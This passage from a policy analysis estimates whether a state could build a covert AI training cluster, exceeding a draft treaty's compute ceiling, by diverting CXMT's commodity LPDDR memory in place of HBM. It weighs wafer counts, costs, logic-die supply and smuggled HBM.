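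With 100 users at 4,000 tokens each, the accelerator would have to read about 204 gigabytes per step, 70 of weights and 134 of cache. At 683 GB/s, each user would get 3.3 tokens a second, for a total of 335. Adding users could not raise the total above about 510 tokens a second, because reading the caches alone would take up all the bandwidth. An accelerator with 8 TB/s of bandwidth would have a ceiling of nearly 6,000.

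The operator could also divide the model among several accelerators. Twelve LPDDR5X buses have a combined bandwidth of 8.2 TB/s, enough for 117 tokens a second. But the accelerators would have to exchange partial results perhaps 160 times per token, twice in each of 80 layers. The speed would fall to 99 tokens a second if each exchange took 10 microseconds, and to 60 if each took 50. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models the trade-off between speed and cost, accounting for both network delays and bandwidth. Twelve buses would also need twelve processors, which may be harder for a covert programme to get than memory.

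Better model designs and software have made slow memory more useful. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, cuts the key-value cache to about a tenth of its original size. Compressing weights to four bits halves the 70 gigabytes in the example to 35. Mixture-of-experts models read only the experts they need for each token. In Intel's comparison of models from Llama 2 70B to the trillion-parameter Chinese model Kimi K2, the weights an accelerator had to store grew about sevenfold, while the bytes it read per token fell by about three quarters (ServeTheHome, *Intel Crescent Island 160GB to 480GB LPDDR5X AI GPU at Hot Chips*, 2026). This favours memory with large capacity and modest bandwidth, though the saving shrinks when many users' tokens use different experts.

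Another technique, speculative decoding, uses a small model to predict the next few tokens and the large model to check them all in one pass. Intel found that each pass produced between 2.9 and 4.9 tokens. At best, that would raise the LPDDR5X system from 10 tokens a second to between 28 and 48, ignoring the time the small model takes. HBM systems can use all these methods too, so the gap between the two types of memory would remain.

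### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and mixes both kinds of work. The model writes many attempts at a problem. A program or another model scores them, and the training system adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Adjusting the weights resembles pretraining, but the model generates the attempts token by token.

The slowdown depends on the share of time spent writing. H100 memory is 4.9 times as fast as the 683 GB/s bus. If writing took half the time on H100s, the same work would take about three times as long with LPDDR5X. If writing took 80% of the time, the work would take about four times as long.

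A state could compensate for the slower memory by adding accelerators. Copies of the model writing separate attempts do not need to exchange data until they receive new weights, so they do not need a fast network between them. If the state had some HBM accelerators, perhaps built with stacks China imported before the 2024 controls, it should use them to write attempts and leave the weight updates to the LPDDR machines. LPDDR5X would be a poor choice for serving a finished model to millions of people if HBM were available, but a secret project might have only a few hundred users.

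### Accelerators that use LPDDR

Companies already sell AI accelerators with LPDDR as their main memory, almost all for inference, which means running finished models.

| Accelerator | Memory | Bandwidth | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Atlas 300I Duo | 48 or 96 GB LPDDR4X | 408 GB/s | Inference and video analysis |
| Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 Ultra | 128 GB LPDDR4X | 548 GB/s | Inference |
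| Qualcomm AI200 | 768 GB LPDDR5X | About 7,400 GB/s | Inference |
| Intel Crescent Island | 160 GB LPDDR5X, up to 480 GB on partners' cards | About 684 GB/s (estimate) | Inference |
| Sunrise Qiwang S3 | LPDDR6 | Not given | Inference |

Cost is probably the main reason vendors sell LPDDR even for the work that needs the most bandwidth. MatX, a company that designs AI chips, puts typical efficiency at about 70% in training but only 10% in inference. A buyer who would use only a tenth of a very fast processor may prefer a cheaper one with lots of inexpensive memory. Ma and Patterson calculate that HBM became 35% more expensive per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025, while the price of DDR4, the standard before DDR5, nearly halved between 2022 and 2025. Prices of every type of memory then jumped in 2026.

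The Atlas 300I Duo is the most relevant to CXMT because it uses LPDDR4X, and CXMT is now the largest supplier of that memory. According to Huawei's *Atlas 300I Duo Inference Card User Guide 12*, the card has two processors that share 408 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Huawei rates the pair at up to 280 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about a seventh of an H100. The processors are slow enough that the memory suits them fairly well. They have to process about 340 tokens at a time to stay busy, close to the H100's 300. Memory therefore wouldn't slow training much on a cluster of these cards, but replacing each H100 would take about seven cards, each with its own network connection.

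Qualcomm has gone furthest in getting high bandwidth from LPDDR. Qualcomm's *AI200* gives a bandwidth of 414 TB/s for a rack of 56 cards, or 7.4 TB/s per card, which is nearly as much as the MI350X. Each card would need between 5,500 and 7,000 data lines to reach that bandwidth, depending on the speed of the memory. However, the memory is slow relative to its capacity. The card would need 104 milliseconds to read all its memory once, compared with 36 milliseconds for the MI350X. The rack can draw up to 140 kilowatts, or 2.5 kilowatts per card, which would make it harder to hide.

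Qualcomm's *AI250*, the successor to the AI200, adds processing close to the memory, so less data has to travel to the main processor. Its "effective" bandwidth is 133 TB/s per card, 18 times the AI200's. This figure isn't directly comparable with the others, since part of the work happens before the data reaches the main processor.

Intel has not published Crescent Island's bandwidth. Tom's Hardware estimates 684 GB/s, which matches the 512-bit bus in the examples above. The card draws 350 watts and needs only air cooling. Its largest version would hold more memory than AMD's HBM4-based MI450X, which has 432 gigabytes according to Wccftech. Customers were due to receive samples in the second half of 2026, with a full launch in 2027 (TweakTown).

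The Qiwang S3 is the clearest example among new Chinese designs. Sunrise, a Hangzhou company that split off from the AI developer SenseTime, launched it on 27 January 2026 as the first Chinese GPU to use LPDDR6. TrendForce reported in April that a new funding round would pay for mass production. CXMT has since begun making LPDDR6, so a Chinese accelerator like the S3 could now use Chinese memory. Sunrise also plans a 2028 chip it calls "secure and controllable", a phrase Chinese companies use for products that don't depend on foreign suppliers.

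Huawei instead used its own high-bandwidth memory in its main 2026 inference card, the Atlas 350. The card has 112 gigabytes of memory and bandwidth of 1.4 TB/s, according to Tech Edition's *Huawei unveils Atlas 350 accelerator with high-performance AI compute capabilities*. That is twice the bandwidth of a 512-bit LPDDR5X bus, even though Huawei markets the card for prefill, where bandwidth matters least. Huawei evidently thought the extra bandwidth was worth the difficulty of making specialized memory.

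Nobody appears to have published results from training a large language model on accelerators that use LPDDR or DDR5 as their main memory. The closest example is the MLU370-X8, a 2021 card from the Chinese chip designer Cambricon with 48 gigabytes of LPDDR5. Slides from ZOMI Course, a Chinese course on AI systems, list it among Cambricon's training products. It has less than a third of the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, and its links to other cards have a third of the bandwidth of the A100's. The estimate of an 11% slowdown in pretraining has therefore not been publicly tested, and immature software could easily slow a new accelerator more than its memory does.

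## How much of CXMT's output would a covert cluster take?

CXMT could make the main memory for 100,000 accelerators in less than a day. A smaller cluster, just big enough to break the draft treaty's training ceiling within six months, would need about 13 minutes of production. Counting the DDR5 in the servers more than triples both figures, but both stay small compared with a month's output.

### Memory for 100,000 accelerators

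The number of wafers comes from a short formula:

wafers = accelerators × gigabytes per accelerator ÷ gigabytes per die ÷ good dies per wafer

An accelerator with a 512-bit LPDDR5X bus would need eight memory packages to fill it, if each package has 64 data lines, as in a typical phone. CXMT offers LPDDR5X in packages of 12, 16 and 24 gigabytes, according to TrendForce. Eight of the 16-gigabyte packages hold 128 gigabytes, as much as Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 Ultra. A 16-gigabit die stores 2 gigabytes, so each accelerator would need 64 dies.

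A wafer fits about 970 of CXMT's 16-gigabit DDR5 dies, based on the TechInsights measurement on SemiWiki. An LPDDR5X die should be about the same size, since Samsung's 16-gigabit LPDDR5X die is less than 4% smaller than SK Hynix's DDR5 die of the same generation and capacity.

Yield is the least certain number. 3dtested's *China's CXMT begins producing DDR5 memory* cites an estimate of about 80% from experts who spoke to ZDNet Korea, although the same report assumed that CXMT was using its older G3 process. Other estimates run as high as 90%, so 80% is a cautious choice. An 80% yield gives 776 good dies per wafer.

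- 100,000 accelerators × 128 gigabytes = 12.8 million gigabytes
- 12.8 million gigabytes ÷ 2 gigabytes per die = 6.4 million dies
- 6.4 million dies ÷ 776 good dies per wafer = about 8,250 wafers

CXMT starts about 300,000 wafers a month, so the cluster would take 2.7% of one month's wafers, or 0.23% of a year's.

CXMT's sales provide a check that doesn't depend on die size or yield. Judging by its revenue and the average price in 박, less a small discount, the company sold roughly 1.2 to 1.3 exabytes in the third quarter. Spread over 900,000 wafers, that is equivalent to 685 to 720 good dies per wafer. At 720, the cluster would need about 8,900 wafers, or 3% of a month's starts. The sales figure is probably lower partly because the memory sold that quarter came from wafers started earlier, when CXMT's factories were smaller.

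A cluster of 100,000 accelerators is realistic. Zhang reports that in July 2026 the Chinese company Sugon put into operation a system built for more than 100,000 Chinese-designed cards. Suppose each accelerator has a peak speed of 2 × 10^14 operations a second, about a fifth of an H100's, and averages 30% of that in practice. The cluster would reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations in about two days, and 10^26 in a little over six months.

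### A training run at the treaty's ceiling

A state that only wanted to reach 10^24 operations could use far fewer chips by running them for longer. At the same speed and efficiency, one accelerator does 6 × 10^13 useful operations a second. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so finishing in that time would take 1,057 accelerators, or about 1,100 to allow for breakdowns.

Their memory comes to 140,800 gigabytes, which is 70,400 dies or 91 wafers. CXMT starts that many wafers in 13 minutes.

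The 30% efficiency is a deliberately low guess to allow for new hardware with immature software. Scher and colleagues assumed 50% when they estimated what training runs cost. At 50%, about 630 accelerators and 52 wafers would be enough.

The cluster would still be far over the draft treaty's limits for undeclared hardware. Its 1,100 accelerators have the computing speed of about 220 H100s, while the treaty's limit is 16. The memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes is stricter for this design, because ten of these accelerators have that much.

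The number of wafers needed grows in proportion to the training ceiling. Under the most permissive proposals, which would allow runs of up to 10^27 operations, a violator who wanted to finish in six months would need about 1.1 million accelerators. Their memory would take about 91,000 wafers, or nine days of CXMT's output.

### Which assumption matters most

The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

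| Change | 100,000 accelerators (wafers) | Share of one month's starts | 10^24-operation run (wafers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,250 | 2.7% | 91 |
| Yield of 90% | 7,330 | 2.4% | 81 |
| Yield of 50% | 13,200 | 4.4% | 145 |
| 50% more dies per wafer, as CXMT claims for G5 | 5,500 | 1.8% | 60 |
| 96 GB per accelerator | 6,190 | 2.1% | 68 |
| 480 GB per accelerator | 30,900 | 10.3% | 340 |
| Fewer, faster accelerators, each equal to an H100 | 1,670 | 0.6% | 18 |
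| Four times as many accelerators | 33,000 | 11% | 363 |
| 50% yield, 480 GB and four times as many accelerators | 198,000 | 66% | 2,180 |

Yield matters least. Even if it fell back to 50%, Citigroup's estimate for the start of DDR5 production, the number of wafers needed would rise by only 60%.

Memory per accelerator has a wider range, from 96 to 480 gigabytes. The low figure comes from filling the bus with CXMT's smallest packages, and the high figure is the largest version of Intel's Crescent Island. Training needs far less than 480 gigabytes per chip once engineers have split the model's data across a cluster this size. Designers would fit even 96 or 128 gigabytes mainly for bandwidth, because a wide bus needs many packages.

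The wafer count depends most on the number of accelerators. It is 20 times higher with chips a quarter as fast as the base case than with chips as fast as an H100. A state might need the larger number of accelerators because its chips were slow, or because it wanted to do a lot of reinforcement learning, which could take about four times as long with LPDDR5X as with HBM.

However, slow chips don't have to use more memory in total. A processor that is a quarter as fast needs only a quarter of the bandwidth to stay equally busy. A designer could give it two packages instead of eight, and four such chips would use the same 128 gigabytes as one faster chip. The table's figure of 33,000 wafers applies if every slow chip keeps the full bus. The cluster's total memory use depends mainly on how many gigabytes it has for each unit of useful computing.

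The last row combines pessimistic values for all three assumptions. Even then, the accelerators' memory would take about 20 days of CXMT's output, and the smaller training run would take about five hours' worth.

### The servers' own DDR5

Accelerators sit in servers with ordinary processors, which load training data, save copies of the model and run the operating system. These processors need their own memory. Nvidia's DGX H100 server has eight accelerators and 2 terabytes of this memory, and a Chinese server might be similar.

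On that basis, 100,000 accelerators need 12,500 servers with a total of 25 million gigabytes of DDR5, almost twice the capacity of the accelerators' own memory. Server modules also carry extra dies for error correction, up to a quarter more than their stated capacity requires. With those included, the servers would need 15.6 million dies, or about 20,100 wafers.

The whole cluster would then take about 28,400 wafers, or 9.5% of one month's starts. The smaller training run would take about 310 wafers instead of 91.

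A state trying to save memory could cut the servers' DDR5 most easily. Training mostly uses the accelerators, so 512 gigabytes per server would probably be enough, which would reduce the DDR5 for the large cluster to about 5,000 wafers. But engineers might prefer to keep 2 terabytes per server and store the optimiser's data there.

### The same capacity in HBM

The accelerators' 12.8 million gigabytes would take 8,250 wafers as LPDDR5X but at least 25,000 as HBM, based on Wang and colleagues' like-for-like ratio of more than three to one in bits per wafer.

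A like-for-like ratio probably doesn't account for CXMT's low HBM yields. Wang and colleagues estimate that only about 35% of its HBM3 dies pass testing and 70% of its eight-layer stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. A commodity memory yield of 80% is 3.2 times as high. If the ratio assumes equal yields, CXMT would need around 80,000 wafers to make the same capacity in HBM, nearly ten times as many as for LPDDR5X.

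CXMT also has far fewer wafers available for HBM. At its end-2025 rate of 5,000 a month, 80,000 wafers would have taken 16 months. At the 30,000 a month expected by the end of 2026, they would take all of CXMT's HBM output for nearly three months, leaving none for Huawei or anyone else. Wang and colleagues forecast 55,000 a month at the end of 2027 and 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. If they are right, this advantage of commodity memory will shrink.

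LPDDR5X could be nearly as useful as the same capacity of HBM for pretraining. But for a programme that consisted mostly of reinforcement learning, the cluster might need four times as many LPDDR5X accelerators, whose memory would take 33,000 wafers. HBM would take 25,000 wafers at equal yields and 80,000 at CXMT's present yields, so LPDDR5X saves wafers in this case mainly because CXMT's HBM yields are still low.

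### What the memory is worth in a shortage

Diversion means taking part of a known factory's output for an undeclared use. It is unusually expensive in late 2026 because CXMT could sell every diverted die to someone else.

At Counterpoint's third-quarter average price of $1.90 per gigabit, the accelerators' memory in the large case is worth about $195 million. The servers' DDR5 adds $475 million, for a total of $670 million. The total is rough because the average includes HBM and CXMT charges a little less than its competitors. The smaller training run would use about $7 million of memory, including the servers' DDR5.

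CXMT's gross margin in the third quarter was 89.53%, according to *长鑫科技前三季净利1320.4亿元* (杨, 2026). At that margin, memory that sells for $670 million costs the company about $70 million to make, and somebody would have to give up the other $600 million in gross profit.

Who pays depends on how the state gets the memory. If a government agency bought it at the market price through a front company, CXMT would lose nothing and the full $670 million would come out of a secret budget. If officials ordered CXMT to hand it over at cost, the shareholders would lose the profit. The state is a large shareholder, so it would bear part of that loss.

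Prices are still rising, but more slowly. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM will rise 10–15% in the fourth quarter. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects further increases in every quarter of 2027, shrinking from 5–10% in the first to 0–5% in each of the last two. If these forecasts hold, memory will cost 19–51% more at the end of 2027 than in the third quarter of 2026, and the memory for the large cluster would be worth between $800 million and $1 billion.

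Industry sources cited in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) expect DRAM supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. But TrendForce expects bit shipments to grow in the fourth quarter as suppliers expand. Han's sources may be describing the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts. Either way, a Chinese company that lost a delivery from CXMT would have trouble replacing it.

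The companies most likely to lose out are ones that Beijing wants to succeed. *审计报告* lists Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Lenovo and Xiaomi among CXMT's customers. CXMT's president, Cao Kanyu, said in November that several major customers had signed long-term supply agreements. The memory in the large case, including the memory in its servers, would be enough for about 3.7 million phones with 12 gigabytes each. A diversion that large would have to come from uncommitted output or leave one of these customers short.

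CXMT's growth makes this easier. Wang and colleagues expect it to add about 85,000 wafers a month of capacity during 2026. The lines it adds in an average quarter could make all the memory for the large cluster in about six weeks. Existing customers would still get as much memory as before, and would only wait a little longer for more.

### Would the cost deter a state?

The strongest reason to think it might is that memory is now a large part of the cost of any AI cluster. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash will take up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The large cluster in this calculation has about the same computing speed as 20,000 H100s, which would have cost around $630 million at 2025 prices. Its memory alone is worth slightly more than that, which would matter to a government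 with a fixed budget for secret computing.

But a state willing to break a treaty for such a cluster would probably pay. 杨 reports that CXMT's operations brought in 254.8 billion yuan (about $38 billion) of cash in the first nine months of 2026. The memory for the large cluster is worth less than 2% of that, and the $7 million for a run at the treaty's ceiling would hardly matter to any government.

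China may also soon openly divert even more of CXMT's wafers from commodity memory to AI. If government pressure helps push CXMT's HBM allocation to nearly 30,000 wafers a month, the company will give up more of its better-paying commodity wafers each month than the large covert cluster would need in total.

The memory shortage may end before there is a treaty. Memory prices have collapsed before. In 2023, CXMT's average price fell by 47% for DDR products and 43% for LPDDR, according to *审计报告*. In 2024 it turned over its stock only 1.29 times, so it held about nine months' worth of goods on average, including unfinished wafers. A secret government order would have helped the company in a year like that.

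An AI agreement could itself lower memory prices. If governments agreed to stop the largest training runs, companies would probably build fewer AI data centres and order less memory, so diverting memory to a covert cluster would become cheaper just as the rules took effect.

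## What else would a covert cluster need, and would it need commodity memory at all?

A covert cluster would need advanced logic dies as well as memory, and these dies are much scarcer in China than ordinary DRAM. It would not strictly need commodity memory. China has enough HBM, from its foreign stockpile, smuggling and CXMT's first HBM lines, for a cluster that could exceed the draft treaty's training ceiling. One of Huawei's standard 2025 systems could exceed that ceiling in a little over four months.

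### The other parts

| Part | Availability in China |
|---|---|
| Logic dies | Scarce, with many chip designers competing for one company's capacity |
| Packaging | Good, though attaching HBM is harder than ordinary packaging |
| Network equipment | Good systems, possibly with switch chips from Taiwan |
| Server processors | Available, possibly also from Taiwan |
| Power and cooling | Plentiful |
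| Engineers | Plentiful in general, but few with experience of large training runs on Chinese chips |

Foreign chip companies have sent assembly work to China for decades, giving firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian a lot of practice. In a study of Huawei's chip production, Epoch AI counts packaging as one of the Chinese industry's strengths.

A covert cluster would also need networking. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C accelerators across 16 racks, with copper cables inside each rack and optical links between racks. Each accelerator can send 400 GB/s to the others. Each of Nvidia's Blackwell chips can send 900 GB/s, but only within a group of 72. By Epoch AI's figures, a 910C is nearly four fifths as fast as an H100, so one CloudMatrix is about as fast as 300 H100s. At 30% efficiency, it would perform 10^24 operations in about 129 days.

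Some of this equipment may depend on Taiwan. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues believe that TSMC makes Huawei's switch chips through shell companies and that Huawei is stockpiling them (*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis, 2025). They think TSMC has made Huawei's server processors too. If that supply ended, SMIC would have to make these chips, leaving fewer wafers for accelerators.

Power is not a serious obstacle for the Chinese state. Suppose each accelerator draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling. A few hundred accelerators would need well under a megawatt, and 40,000 would need 60 megawatts, about as much as a large but ordinary data centre uses today.

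Skilled people may be harder to find than electricity. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with Huawei engineers helping, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software has had time to improve since then, but a secret project would probably still have to recruit from a small group of people who already have important jobs at well-known companies.

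### How many logic dies can China make?

SMIC is the only contract manufacturer in China with a 7-nanometre-class process, the kind that AI accelerators need, according to James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. The whole company ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. Its advanced capacity is disputed:

| Source | Advanced wafers a month |
|---|---|
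| SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* | Nearly 50,000 in 2025 |
| Patel and colleagues | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027 |
| TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) | Fewer than 20,000 in early 2026, with a target of 100,000 in one to two years |

The last row comes from Nikkei's sources, who were presumably giving monthly figures. They described output for the whole country, while SemiAnalysis estimated SMIC's capacity, but output and capacity should not differ this much for a company this busy. The two figures may cover different processes. Working with both 20,000 and 60,000 is safer.

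A wafer yields few accelerators. Huawei's current generation, the Ascend 950, has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and a wafer has room for about 143 such dies. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of Huawei's phone chips, at 137 square millimetres, have no defects. At the same defect density, about 35% of the larger dies would work, or 50 per wafer. That is enough for 25 accelerators, or 20 if a fifth fail in packaging.

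The large cluster in the earlier calculation had the computing speed of about 20,000 H100s. An Ascend 950 has half the speed of an H100, so the state would need 40,000 of them. With 128 gigabytes each, they would compare like this:

| | Wafers needed | Share of one month's supply |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, if China makes 20,000 advanced wafers a month | 2,000 | 10% |
| Logic, if it makes 60,000 | 2,000 | 3.3% |
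| Accelerators' memory, as LPDDR5X from CXMT | 3,300 | 1.1% |

So the logic dies would take three to nine times as large a share of the available supply as the memory would, and they would be harder to replace. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's 7nm capacity as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than the ability to design them. In November, SMIC said it expected the AI chip supply chain to stay tight through 2027 (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*).

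Finishing a run at the treaty's ceiling in six months, however, would take about 440 Ascend 950s. Their logic dies would fit on 22 wafers, too few to delay phone production.

SMIC may also lose its monopoly. Patel and colleagues describe a network of factories that they believe Huawei owns and runs, some of which US export controls do not cover. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Monitors who counted dies only at SMIC would have to be sure that none of these factories had started making dies too.

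### Does HBM still limit Huawei?

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues concluded that Huawei was running out of HBM, not logic dies. They estimated that it had shipped 507,000 Ascend accelerators in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. Logic dies from SMIC, together with a stock of 2.9 million that TSMC had made for Huawei in breach of export controls, could have supported many more. They calculated that in 2026 China's advanced logic capacity could support more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs, but CXMT's HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000.

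Beijing's behaviour supported their conclusion. In trade talks that year, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

The HBM shortage has continued. In October 2026, Chinese chip designers still could not get enough advanced memory to raise their output, according to sources cited in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Huawei and three of its Chinese rivals had raised their accelerator prices by 20% to 50% the month before, as memory costs rose. Popa adds that sales at Cambricon, one of those rivals, missed expectations as chip supply tightened. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up.

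But Huawei has increased its output. Patel and colleagues had predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than a million accelerators in 2026. Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.5 million, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected the same number. The last column gives each group in H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's total of 880,000.

| Accelerator | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
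|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Probably similar to LPDDR | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Half of these accelerators do not use HBM. The 2025 finding therefore still holds for accelerators with HBM, but it no longer gives an upper limit for Huawei's total. Patel and colleagues had dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for leading models that rely on reinforcement learning, or for serving models on a large scale, but Huawei evidently decided that chips with slower memory were still worth making.

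China's logic chip production could plausibly have supported all this, even on the lowest estimate of its capacity. At 20 accelerators per wafer, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s would need about 53,500 wafers, or 22% of a year's output at 20,000 wafers a month. But if half as many dies worked, the share would rise to 45%, leaving less for other Chinese designers.

### Accelerators without HBM

Epoch AI's case that the 950PR uses something like LPDDR is circumstantial. A purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Huawei was mass-producing the chip in early 2026, when CXMT was making plenty of LPDDR but very little HBM. The 950PR's bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s is also half that of the older 910C. Huawei's Atlas 350 card appears to use a slightly cut-down version of this chip, so the "high-bandwidth memory" Huawei advertises for the card may not be HBM in the usual sense.

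The 950PR's memory may not be off-the-shelf LPDDR5X either. At 9,600 million transfers a second, reaching 1.6 TB/s takes about 1,330 data lines, or 21 standard packages with 64 lines each. The smallest package CXMT is known to offer holds 12 gigabytes, so 21 of them would hold 252 gigabytes, but the 950PR has only 128. Epoch AI suggests that CXMT could have designed a custom part for Huawei, which would fit these figures better. An inspector might recognise a custom part more easily than an ordinary phone chip, but only after it had left the factory's general stock of wafers.

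CXMT can easily supply this memory, whatever its exact type. If it takes as much silicon as ordinary LPDDR5X, all 750,000 units would use about 62,000 wafers, or six days of CXMT's production.

The 950PR is better balanced for training than the LPDDR accelerators described earlier. It has half the computing speed of an H100 and nearly half the bandwidth, so memory bandwidth should limit it in pretraining hardly more than it limits an H100. However, Huawei sells it for prefill, and nobody seems to have published a large training run on it.

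Leaving out HBM also makes packaging simpler, because LPDDR does not have to share an interposer with the logic dies. The 950PR still needs some advanced packaging to join its two logic dies and several smaller ones. A state could avoid most of that difficulty by using a single smaller die, but it would then need more accelerators.

Once memory is no longer scarce, the supply of logic chips becomes the limit. If SMIC used half of 20,000 advanced wafers a month for accelerators, that would be enough for 2.4 million Ascend 950s a year. Their memory would take up about 6% of CXMT's output, so CXMT could supply memory for many more accelerators than SMIC could make processors for.

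A cluster with slower memory needs more logic dies, because it has to make up for the lost speed with more accelerators. The two versions of the Ascend 950 have the same logic dies, but the HBM version, the 950DT, has a bandwidth of 4 TB/s, two and a half times that of the 950PR. If the 950DT spent 80% of a reinforcement-learning run generating text, the 950PR would take 2.2 times as long. To finish on schedule, a state would need 2.2 times as many accelerators, and therefore 2.2 times as many logic dies. For the large cluster, that would raise the logic requirement from 2,000 wafers to 4,400, or 22% of a month's supply on the lower estimate.

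LPDDR is therefore a good way to get more accelerators when HBM is scarce but logic is not, as in China in 2026. It becomes less attractive as HBM gets easier to find. Huawei's published accelerator plans up to 2029 do not include another chip with memory this slow, according to Epoch AI, although a severe shortage could change them.

### Foreign HBM

The United States announced its controls on HBM sales to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Wang and colleagues say the rule covers HBM2E, a generation from around 2020, and everything better, but Patel and colleagues place the limit just above HBM2E. The controls apply to Samsung and SK Hynix as well as Micron, so all three major suppliers have had to stop open sales of the HBM that Chinese designers want.

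Suppliers and their customers had plenty of warning, because officials and the press had been discussing the controls for months. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Samsung's direct sales came to 11.4 million stacks, and other suppliers and routes brought the total to about 13 million. Negotiations over an AI treaty would last much longer and be mostly public, so a government that planned to cheat could build a large stockpile before inspections began.

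Most of this stockpile has gone into Huawei's products. Patel and colleagues thought it would run out by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei entered 2026 with enough of it left for 280,000 more 910Cs. That estimate rises to 430,000 when Epoch accounts for smuggled memory that replaced some of the stock in 2025. Epoch expects Huawei to use up the rest this year.

A small reserve would still be very useful to a covert programme. A CloudMatrix's 384 accelerators use 3,072 stacks, about one in every 4,200 that China bought.

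New HBM also still arrives illegally. Patel and colleagues think they ended the Taiwanese scheme to ship removable HBM by exposing it, but they expected other schemes to exist. Wang and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that some Chinese companies still get HBM3 through foreign offices or partners in third countries. Intermediaries may also still ship HBM in partly assembled modules. According to Reuters, memory from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price.

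Epoch AI's figure of 80,000 accelerators with smuggled HBM in 2026 is little more than an informed guess. Epoch AI counts unusually high revenue at two Taiwanese distributors as smuggling and assumes a price of $15 a gigabyte. But even if the true figure were a tenth of that, it would be 18 times the 440 accelerators a state needs for a run at the treaty's ceiling. At $150 a gigabyte, ten times the assumed price, the HBM for 440 accelerators with 96 gigabytes each would cost about $6 million.

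### CXMT's HBM

CXMT is expanding its HBM lines from about 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and they are forecast to reach 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Wang and colleagues expect the company's share of the world's HBM wafers to grow from 1% in 2025 to 12% in 2028.

It has moved through the generations quickly, at least in samples:

| Date | Reported progress |
|---|---|
| 2024 | CXMT begins developing HBM3E |
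| October 2025 | Samples of HBM3 reach Huawei and its partners |
| June 2026 | CXMT is still struggling to supply eight-layer HBM3 reliably |
| August 2026 | Small quantities of HBM3E are in production |
| October 2026 | Several Chinese designers have samples of HBM3E, with limited production due within two months |
| 2027 | CXMT plans to expand production |

Li wrote the October 2025 report. Wang and colleagues wrote the June 2026 one, and they already thought CXMT might skip HBM3 and concentrate on HBM3E. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported the HBM3E production. According to The Investor, Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head were testing the memory with their processors and could put it in products in 2027.

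The reported HBM3E yield of 20% to 30% comes from two anonymous people who spoke to Reuters in October. One of them said CXMT had sent customers two versions, a standard design and one with changes meant to improve the yield. CXMT did not comment.

The range is believable because it is close to Wang and colleagues' earlier estimate of a 25% yield for eight-layer HBM3. They expected HBM3E to have a lower yield at first. If Reuters' sources are right, CXMT has reached roughly the same yield on a product that is harder to make, although the two figures may not measure the same thing.

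Better yields will take time. Zakaria reports that CXMT is adopting SK Hynix's method of bonding the layers, which heats the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with a special compound. The method is faster and removes heat better, but thin dies tend to warp. SK Hynix spent several years developing its compound with a Japanese company, Namics, which supplies it exclusively. CXMT will probably have to do the same with a Chinese supplier.

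The next generations of HBM will be harder still for CXMT to make. The die at the bottom of the stack controls how fast data can enter and leave, and from HBM4 onwards the best ones use advanced logic processes. CXMT could use a memory process for that die, as Micron did, but it would lose an estimated 10% of the bandwidth. Zakaria expects CXMT to produce a weaker HBM4 and to struggle with HBM4E, for which it would also want the EUV machines it can't buy.

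A covert programme would not need HBM4E. CXMT's HBM3E reportedly performs about as well as HBM3, the generation used in Nvidia's H100. Low yields would not stop such a programme either. At a 25% yield, CXMT has to start four stacks for every one it can use. That would ruin a business competing with SK Hynix, but a state could afford it for the 1,760 stacks it needs to equip 440 accelerators with four each.

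### Whose memory does Huawei use?

Huawei has not named a source for its own-brand HBM. The 950DT's version, called HiZQ 2.0, holds 144 gigabytes and reaches 4 TB/s.

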